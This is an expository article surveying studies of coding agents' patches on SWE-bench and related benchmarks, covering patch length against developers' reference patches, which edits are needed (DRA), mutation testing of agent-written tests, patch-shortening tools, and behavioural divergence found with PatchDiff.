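Agentless's short patches are not always a good sign either. On tasks expected to take experienced engineers one to four hours, the developers' patches averaged 6.4 hunks and Agentless's averaged 1.8. Ceka and colleagues also read the patches Agentless and SWE-agent wrote for 50 tasks. When both agents succeeded, Agentless's fix was often shorter, but Agentless sometimes repaired a bug in one place and missed the others. SWE-agent did better on tasks that needed new methods, but often wrote more than necessary. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the developers restored Python's default attribute lookup with a seven-line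 change, while an agent wrote 53 lines of checks and fallbacks.

Ceka and colleagues also compared the text of the resolved patches with the reference patches. One measure was *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the median distance was 345 characters for Agentless and 1,467 for SWE-agent. Edit distance doesn't measure differences in behaviour. In the shop program, replacing `{}` with `dict()` takes six edits and doesn't change the behaviour, while replacing `or` with `and` takes three and breaks the fix.

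The other measure used a language model to sort pairs of patches into types of *code clone*. Type 1 clones are identical apart from layout and comments. Type 2 clones also differ in names, fixed values or data types, and Type 3 clones have some statements added, removed or altered. Depending on the agent and model, between 43% and 68% of the resolved patches were not clones of the reference. On easy tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51% of Agentless's patches were Type 1 or 2, compared with 17% of SWE-agent's. Leftover scripts may explain part of this gap, since they could make a patch look unlike the reference even if the fix is the same.

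### Twice the reference's length

Luo and colleagues compared the resolved patches of 28 systems on the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the reference patches. At the median, the systems' total change was 122% larger than the reference's, and they edited 13% more files. All 28 systems exceeded the reference in total change, by between 18% (Agentless) and 15,143% (a system from the company Zai).

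They also checked each patch by hand for edits to tests and reproduction scripts. In the four systems above +1,000%, 79% to 100% of the resolved patches contained such edits. But in the median system only seven patches out of a few hundred did, so tests and scripts can't explain why the typical system's patches were twice as long as the reference patches.

Averaging the ratios probably explains some of the excess, since so many of Verified's reference patches are tiny. But some of it seems to be real. For the median system, the increase in *cyclomatic complexity* (the number of independent paths through the code, which comments don't affect) was 44% larger than the reference's.

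Luo and colleagues then looked for design choices that were associated with long patches. Systems that revise a patch repeatedly averaged +406%, against +96% for those that don't. Systems whose prompts ask for a minimal change averaged +209%, no better than the +191% of systems without that instruction. They conclude that asking for brevity barely helps. However, the comparison is between different systems, and a team may well add the instruction because its agent writes long patches. A proper test would run the same agent with and without the instruction.

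### Setting the tests aside

Goel and colleagues reported a similar main figure in November 2026, but in their data the tests do explain most of it. They analysed 6,728 resolved patches for SWE-bench Verified by 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. For each model, they divided the number of lines the agent changed by the number in the reference patches, first counting all lines, then excluding test files, and then counting only code, also excluding documentation, configuration files and edits that affect only comments or formatting.

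| Lines counted | Lowest model | Median model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 2.33 | 5.10 |
| Outside test files | 0.79 | 1.09 | 2.03 |
| Code only | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.36 |

The first row includes the agents' tests but not the developers', so its figures are not directly comparable. Suppose an agent makes the same four-line fix to the shop program as the developers and adds a 12-line test. Its patch is then 16 lines long, four times the length of the reference. But if the developers' pull request also contained a 20-line test, they wrote 24 lines in total, eight more than the agent.

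The distortion is large because recent agents write so many tests. In the study by Goel and colleagues, 81.5% of the patches edit a test file, and 60% of the lines agents changed are in test files. Models differ a lot in how often they edit tests. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 400 of its patches and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 45 of 367, yet both wrote less code than the developers, with ratios of 0.85 and 0.72. Ranking the two by total lines would mostly show which one writes more tests.

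Only four of the 18 models wrote more code than the developers: three versions of Gemini Flash, with 1.32 to 1.36 times as much, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 1.15 times as much. The median per-task ratio for code is 1.00, so on the typical task agent and developer wrote the same amount. The ratio of the totals is lower, probably because of tasks with long reference patches. Line counts can't show whether the agents kept to the request on those tasks or missed something.

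The pattern is similar on SWE-bench Pro, where reference patches are far longer. Goel and colleagues tried only two models there, and both changed about 9 separate blocks of code per task, compared with 12 for the developers. Shayanfar and colleagues found that the result can reverse even between two benchmarks of new-feature tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's resolved patches were larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. FeatBench uses pull requests that modify existing functions without adding new ones. For each FeatureBench task, at least 100 lines of working code are deleted and the agent has to restore the feature, so the reference patches are long by design.

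Goel and colleagues also sorted the agents' *extra edits* by kind. An edit counts as extra if it changes a test that the grading ignores, or if the task tests still pass without it. On Verified, 61% of the extra edits were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation and 5% to comments or formatting, counting edited blocks rather than lines. Under this definition, nearly every test edit is extra, including tests that a maintainer would have insisted on.

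On DeepSWE the order reverses, with code making up 58% of the extra edits and tests 26%. DeepSWE's feature tasks need far more code than Verified's tasks. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which users edit the code alongside the agent, reports that reference patches average 730 lines for DeepSWE and 13 for Verified. (The DeepSWE figure seems to cover only the 25 tasks that *SWE-Touch* uses.) Features also need longer patches in *RealSWE* (2026), which draws its tasks from Verified and Pro. Its reference patches average 187 lines for features and 82 for bug fixes. The agents' DeepSWE patches have about six times as many blocks as their Verified patches. Because there is much more code in which something can be superfluous, the larger share of code among the extra edits needn't mean that agents are more careless on DeepSWE.

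### What the added tests are worth

Goel and colleagues used *mutation testing* to check whether the agents' tests were useful. This method plants small artificial bugs, called *mutants*, in working code and counts how many the tests catch. In the shop program, a mutant might turn `if not text.strip()` into `if text.strip()`. The tests catch the mutant if at least one that passed before now fails.

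They planted 1,962 mutants in code that agents had changed, across 271 tasks:

| Tests | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% |
| Task tests | 77.1% |

The agents' tests also caught 102 mutants (5.2% of the total) that the task tests missed. That is a respectable result, especially as the agents never saw the task tests. However, the existing tests are a weak comparison because they predate the new code. The agents' tests also have an advantage over the task tests, since the mutants are in the agents' code and the developers wrote the task tests for their own code.

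A more basic limit is that mutation testing measures whether tests detect a change in the code. If an agent misunderstands the issue, writes the wrong fix and then writes a test that expects the wrong result, that test will still catch many mutants. The timing of the tests makes this plausible. In 52% of the patches with test edits, the agent wrote all the surviving tests after it had finished the necessary code. Goel and colleagues found a run in which a test failed before the fix and passed afterwards, the usual evidence that a test captures the bug, in only 8.7% of these patches. GPT-6 Astra did this in 38% of its patches with tests, but most models did it in fewer than 10%.

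Goel and colleagues also had to drop 116 of the 387 suitable tasks from their sample, mostly because of differences in the software environment for Astropy, Sphinx and Django. Django has more tasks in Verified than any other project.

### Shortening a patch afterwards

Luo and colleagues propose leaving the agent as it is and shortening its patch in a separate step. Their tool, RECAP, gives the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch to a fairly small language model (Qwen 3.5, with 27 billion parameters), which writes a more concise version. The model can restructure code as well as delete lines. In one example, it replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a single loop.

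The small model was trained on pairs of long and short patches that fix the same problem. A stronger model produced most of these pairs by inflating developers' patches from SWE-bench tasks outside the test set. The small model learned first to recover the developers' version, and then to prefer that version to its own longer attempts. With only the first stage of training, it cut too much. Across four agents, the patches resolved an average of 325 tasks before refinement, 276 after refinement by the model with only the first stage, and 332 after refinement by the model with both stages.

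RECAP can rewrite every patch, let another language model decide which patches are safe to rewrite, or run tests on each rewrite and return the original if they fail. Averaged over the four agents, total change fell from 242% above the reference to 4%, 10% and 19% above it in these three modes, respectively. SWE-agent accounts for much of the initial excess, since the other three agents averaged 93% above the reference before rewriting. RECAP's model learned from developers' patches, so it is unsurprising that its rewrites are about as long as theirs.

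These are the results when RECAP rewrites everything:

| Agent | Total change against the reference | Tasks resolved | Successes broken | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +18% → −10% | 254 → 258 | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | +691% → +25% | 333 → 357 | 19 | 43 |
| Moatless | +133% → +5% | 354 → 350 | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | +127% → −3% | 359 → 363 | 19 | 23 |

The mode that runs tests scores higher still, with 23 to 42 more tasks resolved per agent and none lost, but it chooses between the original and the rewrite using the benchmark's own tests, which someone fixing a live bug doesn't have. It therefore gets two attempts at each task and keeps whichever one passes.

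Asking for a shorter patch works much less well. When Luo and colleagues gave the same material to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger general-purpose model, the patches shrank but each agent resolved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. Even RECAP, when it rewrote everything, broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had passed, so at least some of the code it cut or rewrote was needed to pass the tests.

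## Whether the extra edits are needed

A line count doesn't distinguish a stray debug message from half of the bug fix. One way to tell them apart is to remove part of the patch and see whether anything breaks. Goel and colleagues applied a method based on this idea, Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), to both agent and reference patches. Agents do slightly better than developers when the task tests are used to judge which edits are needed, but worse under a stricter check.

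### Taking a patch apart

DRA starts from the trajectory of a resolved run and has five steps:

1. Repeat the agent's recorded file edits on the original code, and note which step last wrote or deleted each line. Drop the run if the result differs from the submitted patch. (About 97% of the SWE-bench Verified runs matched.)
2. Split the final patch into *units*. A unit is a block of consecutive changed lines in one file, and two blocks with a single unchanged line between them count as one. A new file is one unit, however long it is.
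3. Trace each unit to the latest step that touched any of its lines, and label that step as debugging, writing the fix, revising the fix or cleaning up. Two fixed rules cover the clearest cases and a language model labels the rest.
4. Put back the original lines of one unit, leave the rest of the patch in place, and run the task tests. The unit is *needed* if a test now fails and *unneeded* if they all pass.
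5. Restore the unit and repeat step 4 for the next one.

The *necessity precision* (NP) of a patch is the share of its units that are needed. If U is the set of units, and n(u) is 1 for a needed unit and 0 for an unneeded one, then:

- NP = (1 / |U|) × Σ n(u)

Since the agent's own tests don't affect the verdict, Goel and colleagues rely mainly on *code necessity*, the same share calculated over code units alone, without tests, documentation, configuration or comments.

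Their example is an invented function, `parse_date`, that raises an error on empty text when it should return `None`. The agent's patch has four units. The first two, a check on the input's type and a debug message, are left over from its investigation. The third is the fix, and the fourth renames a variable. The task test fails only when the fix is missing, so NP = 1/4.

A patch with an NP of 1 is *1-minimal*. The term comes from Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a paper on shrinking inputs that crash a program, such as a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser. An input is 1-minimal if removing any single piece stops the crash. Removing two or more pieces together might still leave a smaller input that crashes, but the number of combinations to test doubles with each additional piece. For a patch with 20 units, testing every single removal takes 20 runs, and testing every combination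 takes about a million.

Removing units one at a time can misclassify both needed and unneeded edits. Suppose an agent guards the shop program against empty settings files in two places, and either guard would be enough. Each guard then counts as unneeded, although the program crashes if both are removed. If the agent instead adds an unrequested feature made up of a new function and a call to it, removing only the function makes the call crash, so the function counts as needed. The size of the units matters too. If an agent rewrites forty consecutive lines to change one, all forty count as a single needed unit.

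### Agents and developers under the task tests

Goel and colleagues applied DRA to 7,660 resolved runs by their 18 models. Of these, 6,728 were the SWE-bench Verified runs whose patch sizes they had compared, and 932 were on DeepSWE. They graded reference patches in the same way, 470 from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from DeepSWE, because developers also write code that the tests don't check. In the shop program, for example, the task tests might load an empty settings file but never reload one. The second hunk of the reference patch would then count as unneeded, even though it fixes half of the bug.

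On SWE-bench Verified, the average code necessity was 0.887 for agent patches and 0.864 for reference patches. Eleven of the 18 models had significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no significant difference, and three (all versions of Gemini Flash) had significantly more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agent patches and 0.785 for reference patches. Two models had significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and none had significantly more.

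These averages make both agent and reference patches look tidier than they are, because a resolved patch with only one code unit automatically scores 1, since removing that unit brings back the bug and makes the tests fail. About 56% of the agent patches and 50% of the reference patches have only one unit. Among patches with at least two, the averages fall to about 0.75 for agent patches and 0.73 for reference patches. When all the units are pooled instead of averaged by patch, 26% of those in agent patches and 33% of those in reference patches are unneeded. Goel and colleagues correctly state that 11% of an agent patch's code is unneeded on average, but a reader could easily take this to mean 11% of all the code in agent patches.

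Models differ from each other more than agents as a group differ from developers:

| Model | Resolve rate, Verified | Code necessity, Verified | Gap to developers, in points | Code necessity, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | +5.9 | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.929 | +5.5 | 0.821 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | +5.2 | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | +4.2 | 0.790 |
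| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | +2.5 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | −7.4 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | −9.5 | 0.748 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolve about the same share of tasks, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded code units per task and Sonnet leaves 0.34. One-unit patches don't explain such differences, since the ranking of the models hardly changes when those patches are excluded. The harness also seems to matter little. Goel and colleagues ran three models in both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, and on the tasks resolved in both, code necessity differed by at most 0.016.

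Across the 18 models, code necessity on Verified has almost no relation to resolve rate (rank correlation −0.10). On DeepSWE the correlation is −0.59, so the models that solve more tasks there also tend to write more code that isn't needed to pass the tests. The stronger models may make more unnecessary edits, or, on DeepSWE's feature tasks, they may write working code for cases the tests don't cover.

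### Written with the fix

Before the main study, Goel and colleagues predicted that at least 40% of the unneeded material would be left over from debugging. For code, the share was 3.9% (154 of 3,987 unneeded units). The agent produced 83% of the unneeded units while writing its fix and 11% while revising it. The scratch scripts that filled many patches in 2024 had almost disappeared from these runs.

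The prediction looks less wrong if tests are counted too, because debugging steps then account for about 26% of the unneeded units. Nearly all of these are regression tests that the agent wrote before the fix, and a maintainer would probably want to keep many of them. The tracing rule is also biased towards the fix, because when an agent writes a line while debugging and edits it later as part of the fix, DRA attributes the whole unit to the later step.

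Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In 4,860 of the runs, the agent's own tests all passed at some point after it first changed the source code, and in 3,035 of those it kept editing. Goel and colleagues rolled these patches back to the moment when the tests first passed. This removed only 150 of 7,419 code units, so the agents had already written most of the unneeded code by then. An agent that stopped as soon as its tests passed would save some time but submit nearly the same code.

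### Does the unneeded code do anything?

Task tests cover only some of what a program does, so code that isn't needed to pass them may still be useful. Goel and colleagues investigated this with *behavioural probes*, modelled on PatchDiff, a tool by Wang and colleagues for finding differences between two patched programs. For each unneeded code unit, a language model is given the issue and the unit's lines, but not the task tests or the reference patch, and writes short scripts that call the affected code and print the results. The scripts run on the agent's full patch, on the agent's patch without the unit, and on the developers' version of the program.

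These are the results for 3,559 unneeded code units from agent patches on SWE-bench Verified:

| What the probes showed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Removing the unit changed nothing | 11.5% |
| The developers' version behaved like the full agent patch | 35.5% |
| The developers' version behaved like the agent patch without the unit | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or the developers' version behaved like neither | 8.4% |

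Of the unneeded units, 89% change what the program does, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the issue, so a reviewer can't approve them unchecked as clutter. The share depends somewhat on which model writes the probes. On 388 units that two models both examined, GPT-6.1 Sol's probes showed a change in 89% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 81%.

In the second row of the table, the agent and the developers wrote code with the same effect, but the task tests didn't cover it. It seems unfair to count such code against the agent. Goel and colleagues therefore defined a stronger check, under which a unit is needed if removing it makes a task test fail or takes away behaviour that the developers' version also has. Under this check, the agents' average rises from 0.887 to 0.925 and the developers' from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents go from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points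 behind. Twelve of the 18 models are now significantly below the developers and none is above.

Much of this reversal follows from how the check works. It counts an agent's unit as needed only if the agent's full patch behaves the same way as the developers' version. When the unit comes from the reference patch, the full patch and the developers' version are the same program, so any developer code with a visible effect on a probe counts as needed, whether or not the issue called for it. The probes covered 432 developer units that the task tests passed without, and the check counted 84% of them as needed. It counted only 35% of the corresponding agent units as needed, although a larger share of those (89%) had a visible effect.

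Suppose the developers' patch to the shop program also converted currency codes to capital letters, while the agent's patch also rejected negative prices. The issue mentions neither change, and no test covers either. Under the stronger check, converting the currency codes counts as needed, but rejecting negative prices doesn't.

Goel and colleagues also tried a rule that treats both sides alike, in which a unit is needed if removing it has any visible effect at all:

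| A unit is needed if removing it... | Developers | Agents | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails a task test | 0.864 | 0.887 | +2.3 |
| fails a task test or removes behaviour the developers' version has | 0.970 | 0.925 | −4.5 |
| fails a task test or changes any probe's output | 0.970 | 0.978 | +0.8 |

The developers score 0.970 in both of the last two rows because the two rules are the same for them. The agents score slightly higher under the last rule, but that rule is very lenient. It counts an unwanted feature or even a new bug as needed as long as the code does something, so it mostly measures how little dead code a patch contains.

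The drop to −4.5 shows that agents often add behaviour missing from the developers' version, which the maintainers merged. It doesn't show that agents add more unnecessary behaviour than developers do, because this measure counts developers' additions as unnecessary only if they have no effect. The task tests miss a lot, but they apply the same standard to both sides. By that standard, agents and developers write about equally necessary code, except for the Gemini Flash models.

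Other evidence also suggests that developers' bug fixes contain more than the fix. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people label each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. They estimate that 66% to 87% of the changes to production code fix the bug. The rest includes refactoring, unrelated improvements, comments and whitespace. Goel and colleagues leave comments and whitespace out of their code units, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, their figure of 0.970 for the developers looks too high.

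People may not be able to settle whether the extra edits are needed either. Herbold and colleagues' labellers reached no agreement on 14.3% of the production-code lines, mostly because they disagreed on whether a change belonged to the fix. Goel and colleagues have prepared a set of 80 code units for human reviewers, but so far only language models have labelled them.

### Removing unneeded code from a finished patch

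Goel and colleagues tried two ways of finding unneeded code without the task tests, both on SWE-bench Verified.

In the *self-audit*, a model receives the issue and its own finished patch, must justify every hunk, and drops the ones it can't justify. Where the original model wasn't available, a closely related one did the audit. In *test-based pruning*, a program removes one code unit at a time and leaves it out if the agent's own tests still pass. A more careful version also requires the project's existing regression tests to pass. The program never removes the last code unit.

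Precision here is the share of dropped code that the stronger check calls unneeded, and recall is the share of all such code that the method drops:

| Method | Code units dropped | Precision | Recall | Patches that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 1,238 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning, agent's tests | 997 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning, agent's and regression tests | 863 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
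| Only units that careful pruning and the audit both drop | 229 | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Pruning finds about twice as much of the unneeded code as the self-audit does, but more than half of what it removes is needed. It usually removes needed code because neither the agent's tests nor the existing tests cover it. If the agent's only test for the shop program loads an empty file, pruning will remove the fix for reloading a file.

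The 89.1% also makes pruning look safer than it is. It covers the 2,495 patches whose run included a test command that worked reliably on its own. Of these, 1,468 had only one code unit, so the program had nothing to remove. The roughly 270 broken patches must therefore all be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed.

The self-audit is much safer, breaking 1.8% of the patches, but it leaves nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code in place. Its precision depends heavily on what counts as unneeded. Judged by the task tests, 78.5% of the dropped units were unneeded, but the figure is 16.4% if only code with no visible effect counts. The audit mostly removes working code that the model later classifies as outside the request.

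The models' choices in the audit also give some support to the stronger check. Among units that the task tests didn't need, models dropped 40.5% of those whose behaviour was missing from the developers' reference patch, compared with 14.7% of those whose behaviour was also in it. The models hadn't seen the reference patch, so they and the developers seem to have a similar idea of what the issue requires.

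### Bugs with a known minimal fix

Real issues don't come with a smallest possible fix to compare against. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) therefore created their own bugs for *When Models Edit Too Much*. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with model solutions and tests, and made one or two small changes to each, such as turning `<` into `<=`, reversing a sort order or shifting a list index by one. They kept a changed function only if it failed its tests. The minimal fix is to undo the changes. In half of the functions this means editing a single *token* (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and it never affects more than two lines.

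A model receives the damaged function with a description of what it should do, and returns a repaired version. Let C be the damaged function, G the version with the minimal fix and M the model's version. The distance d between two versions is their edit distance, counted in tokens instead of characters and divided by the token count of the longer version. The excess is then:

- excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

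Suppose a function has 100 tokens and needs one of them changed, so d(G, C) is 0.01. A model makes the right change but also adds 25 tokens of input checks. Then d(M, C) is 26/125, or 0.208, and the excess is about 0.2. This is close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found among repairs that passed, across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

The models vary widely. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 92% of the functions with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 repaired 81% with an average excess of 0.30. In one task with an off-by-one error, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, although changing one line would have fixed it. Both fixes pass all five tests.

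To see what the extra code consists of, Zhu and colleagues collected 8,195 passing repairs from five models and picked out the 530 with an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted these into categories, and a repair could belong to several:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | A check on the input needs one correction, and GPT-5.5 also adds parsing for JSON, strings and lists |
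| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task again from scratch | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaces a simple fruit count with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift: different outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 writes one JSON array where the original wrote one record per line |
| Feature accretion: extras in plots or reports | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 adds labels, a legend and a grid to a plot |
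| Dependency fallback: backup resources or fixed data | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 adds a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

Four other models given a sample of the repairs mostly agreed with GPT-5.5's labels, but agreement on contract drift was only moderate. The repairs GPT-5.5 labelled were the worst 6% of those that passed. About a third of all passing repairs were no larger than the minimal fix.

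Even when the minimal fix is known, measuring excess sometimes penalizes a model for solving the problem another way. One person checked 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid fixes of a different kind, and four were unclear. The measure does match developers' preferences well. Three developers compared 100 pairs of repairs, and when a majority found one repair easier to review, it had the lower excess in 95% of cases.

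These results look much worse for the models than DRA's, probably for several reasons. The functions are nearly correct and the bugs tiny, so a model needs to change very little. The prompt asks the model to "fix and complete" the function, which may suggest that the code is unfinished, and to return all of it, which makes rewriting it easy. The models are also older than most of those in Goel and colleagues' study.

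A model that replaces a whole function to correct one token has a large excess, but its DRA may be a perfect 1 because the replacement may be a single block of changed lines. DRA can therefore miss data-flow rewrites altogether. These rewrites can't be very common in the repository patches, though, since the typical agent there changes about as many lines of code as the developers do.

### Asking for smaller edits, and training for them

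Zhu and colleagues also ran every model with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to the request. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of functions repaired rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. GPT-5.5's excess fell by nearly half.

Luo and colleagues compared different systems and saw little effect from such instructions. The shortest patches came from systems whose prompts mention brevity only indirectly, which suggests that something other than the prompt wording made them short. Zhu and colleagues changed only the wording, so their study is the better test, though only for short functions.

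The instruction doesn't solve the problem. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs in working programs, and tells every model to edit as little as possible. It scores the share of edited lines that the fix needed, with a small allowance for slightly longer fixes. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the programs, but only 40% of its edits were needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often and scored 72%, the best result of the nine models. Claude Code scored about 50% even though it could run the tests. (These scores are somewhat low because the benchmark leaves out programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly.)

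Goel and colleagues found that models add unneeded code together with the fix. If so, cleaning up debugging leftovers won't help much and the models themselves have to change. Zhu and colleagues tried to change a small open model, Qwen3 4B, through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many repairs and receives a score for each. A passing repair scored 0.1 minus its excess and a failed one scored −0.2, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failure.

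On kinds of bugs that were not in the training data, the model trained this way repaired 78% of the programs with an excess of 0.05. A version rewarded only for passing the tests repaired 74% with an excess of 0.19. A version simply trained to copy minimal fixes repaired 93% of the programs with familiar kinds of bugs but only 46% of those with unfamiliar ones.

Nobody has shown that this carries over to whole repositories. Luo and colleagues tested three earlier methods for writing or isolating small fixes on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the methods were designed for single functions, and agents resolved between 49 and 217 fewer tasks when using the three methods. For their test on real bugs, Zhu and colleagues used only bugs confined to one method from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. Their training cut the small model's excess editing on these bugs from 0.114 to 0.060, but the model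 repaired only about 7% of them with or without the training.

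## How resolved patches behave differently from the reference

Whether two patches look alike doesn't determine whether they behave alike, and they may differ on an input that no task test covers. Researchers search for such inputs with *differential testing*, in which they run both versions of the program on the same input and compare the results. Wang and colleagues tested all 877 patches that had resolved SWE-bench Verified tasks for three agents from around the end of 2024, and found that 260 (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patch. Some of these 260 are plainly wrong, but for most of those the team inspected, the issue text doesn't settle which behaviour is right.

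### The developer tests that the harness skips

Before generating any tests, Wang and colleagues ran all of the projects' existing test files, not just the few that the harness uses, with the agent patch and then with the reference patch. They looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent patch. Some tests are *flaky*, meaning their results vary between runs of the same code, so the researchers repeated each suspicious test 20 times with the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as one that checks for trailing spaces.

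Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one of these tests. Counting them as failures lowers the three agents' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One Django task required storing session data in an older format when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch passed the task tests, but Django's existing function for reading the older format couldn't decode the stored data. The test that catches this is in a file the pull request didn't change.

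This is strong evidence because the patches had already passed the task tests, so the failures must come from older test files, which were not written with the reference patch in mind.

### How PatchDiff looks for differences

To go beyond the existing tests, Wang and colleagues had PatchDiff write new ones aimed at the code where two patches differ. The tool skips any agent patch that matches the reference patch apart from comments. For the rest, it works in five steps:

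1. **Find functions to test.** PatchDiff runs all the developer tests on both versions. Whenever a test reaches a function that either patch changed, the tool records the chain of calls that led there (the *call trace*). The first function in the chain that isn't test code becomes a *target function*.
2. **Collect the context.** For each target, PatchDiff gathers the source files that contain the functions in its call traces and strips out everything unrelated. It also marks the lines where existing tests call the target.
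3. **Write the tests.** The tool picks up to ten targets, preferring those with the shortest route to the changed code. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives both patches, the context and an example call trace from each version. It has to reason about how the patches affect the target, then write a test file that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It writes ten files per target.
4. **Repair them.** If a file doesn't tell the patches apart and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets it back along with the results from the reference version. It then corrects the tests so that they pass there. PatchDiff allows two rounds of this.
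5. **Filter them.** PatchDiff throws out tests that reach the changed code by some route other than a target function. It runs the others 20 times with each patch, and keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

In the shop program, the agent patch makes the fix inside `parse` instead of in its two callers. If the developer tests call only `load_config` and `reload_config`, those are the targets, and PatchDiff finds no difference because both versions treat an empty file the same way. If a developer test calls `parse` directly, `parse` is a target too, and the model can write a test that expects `None` for empty text. The reference version passes that test and the agent's version fails it, so the agent patch counts as behaviourally divergent, although this doesn't show that it is wrong.

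PatchDiff searches for differences only in functions that developers test directly. This limit is reasonable because developers usually have definite expectations about those functions, but it means PatchDiff can't detect differences elsewhere.

General-purpose test generators did much worse than PatchDiff. Wang and colleagues tried two, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose projects ran on a recent enough version of Python. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of these patches, and the other two tools found none. The comparison was rather uneven, however. Pynguin crashed on 93 patches, possibly because of a bug in Pynguin itself, and CoverUp had trouble setting up dependencies such as Django's databases. Both tools are also designed to cover as much code as possible, and neither was given the agent patch.

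### A check that the agent switched off

The task sympy-22714 shows what a generated test can add. In the mathematics library SymPy, creating the point (1, 2) crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither coordinate is imaginary. The crash happened only when the user had switched off evaluation, so that SymPy kept expressions as written instead of working them out.

The complaint comes from a check on the coordinates of a new point:

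```python
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. Normally `im(1)` evaluates to 0, which Python treats as false, so SymPy accepts the point. With evaluation off, `im(1)` remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so SymPy rejects a valid point.

The developers replaced `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, which is true only when the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory put the whole check inside `if evaluate:`, so it doesn't run when evaluation is off. Each patch stops the crash and passes the task tests.

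PatchDiff's test creates a point with evaluation off and a coordinate that really is imaginary, `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, which should raise an error. The reference version raises it. The agent's version creates the invalid point, because the agent skipped the check when evaluation is off instead of correcting it. The original code ran the check in that case, so the patch removed a safeguard that users already had.

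Measures based on the text of the patches do little to reveal the difference in behavior here. Both patches edit the same condition, and the agent's is only about three lines longer. The agent's single block of changes is also necessary, because removing it brings back the crash.

### How many patches diverge

| Agent | Resolved | Fail a developer test | Divergent according to PatchDiff | Divergent, but pass every developer test |
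|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 | 74 |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 | 97 | 81 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 | 60 |
| Total | 877 | 68 | 260 | 215 |

Most of the divergent patches pass every test the developers wrote for the project, so running the full test suite wouldn't have exposed them.

The table also shows that only 45 of the 68 patches that fail a developer test are among the 260 PatchDiff found, so it missed a third of the patches already known to behave differently. If it missed the same share everywhere, the real number of divergent patches would be around 390, or 45%. This estimate is crude because some differences are much easier to trigger than others, but 29.6% is almost certainly too low. The rate also depends on the tasks. It was 42% for the 133 patches in the comparison with Pynguin and CoverUp, and 27% for the rest.

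If every divergent patch counted as a failure, the agents' resolve rates would fall by 17.3 points on average. Learn-by-interact's lead over OpenHands would shrink from 7.2 points to 2.2. This grading would be harsh because the agents never saw the behaviour they had to match.

### Where the differences come from

Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 divergent patches by hand. They broke each agent patch and its reference patch into *atomic semantic changes*, which are sets of edits that add or alter one behaviour, such as the handling of one kind of error. Edits that only tidy the code don't count. They then paired changes that concerned the same behaviour, even if the code looked different or was in a different place, and used the generated tests to work out which change caused the divergence.

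| Pattern | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent implementations: both patches change the same behaviour in different ways | 36 (46.8%) | SymPy: both patches add a missing comma to printed tuples, but not to the same tuples |
| Supplementary change: the agent also changes something that the developers left alone | 21 (27.3%) | SymPy: the agent alters how a check on vectors treats the number 0 |
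| No alignment: the patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) | Django: the agent alters the class `IsNull`, while the developers alter the condition for reporting an error |
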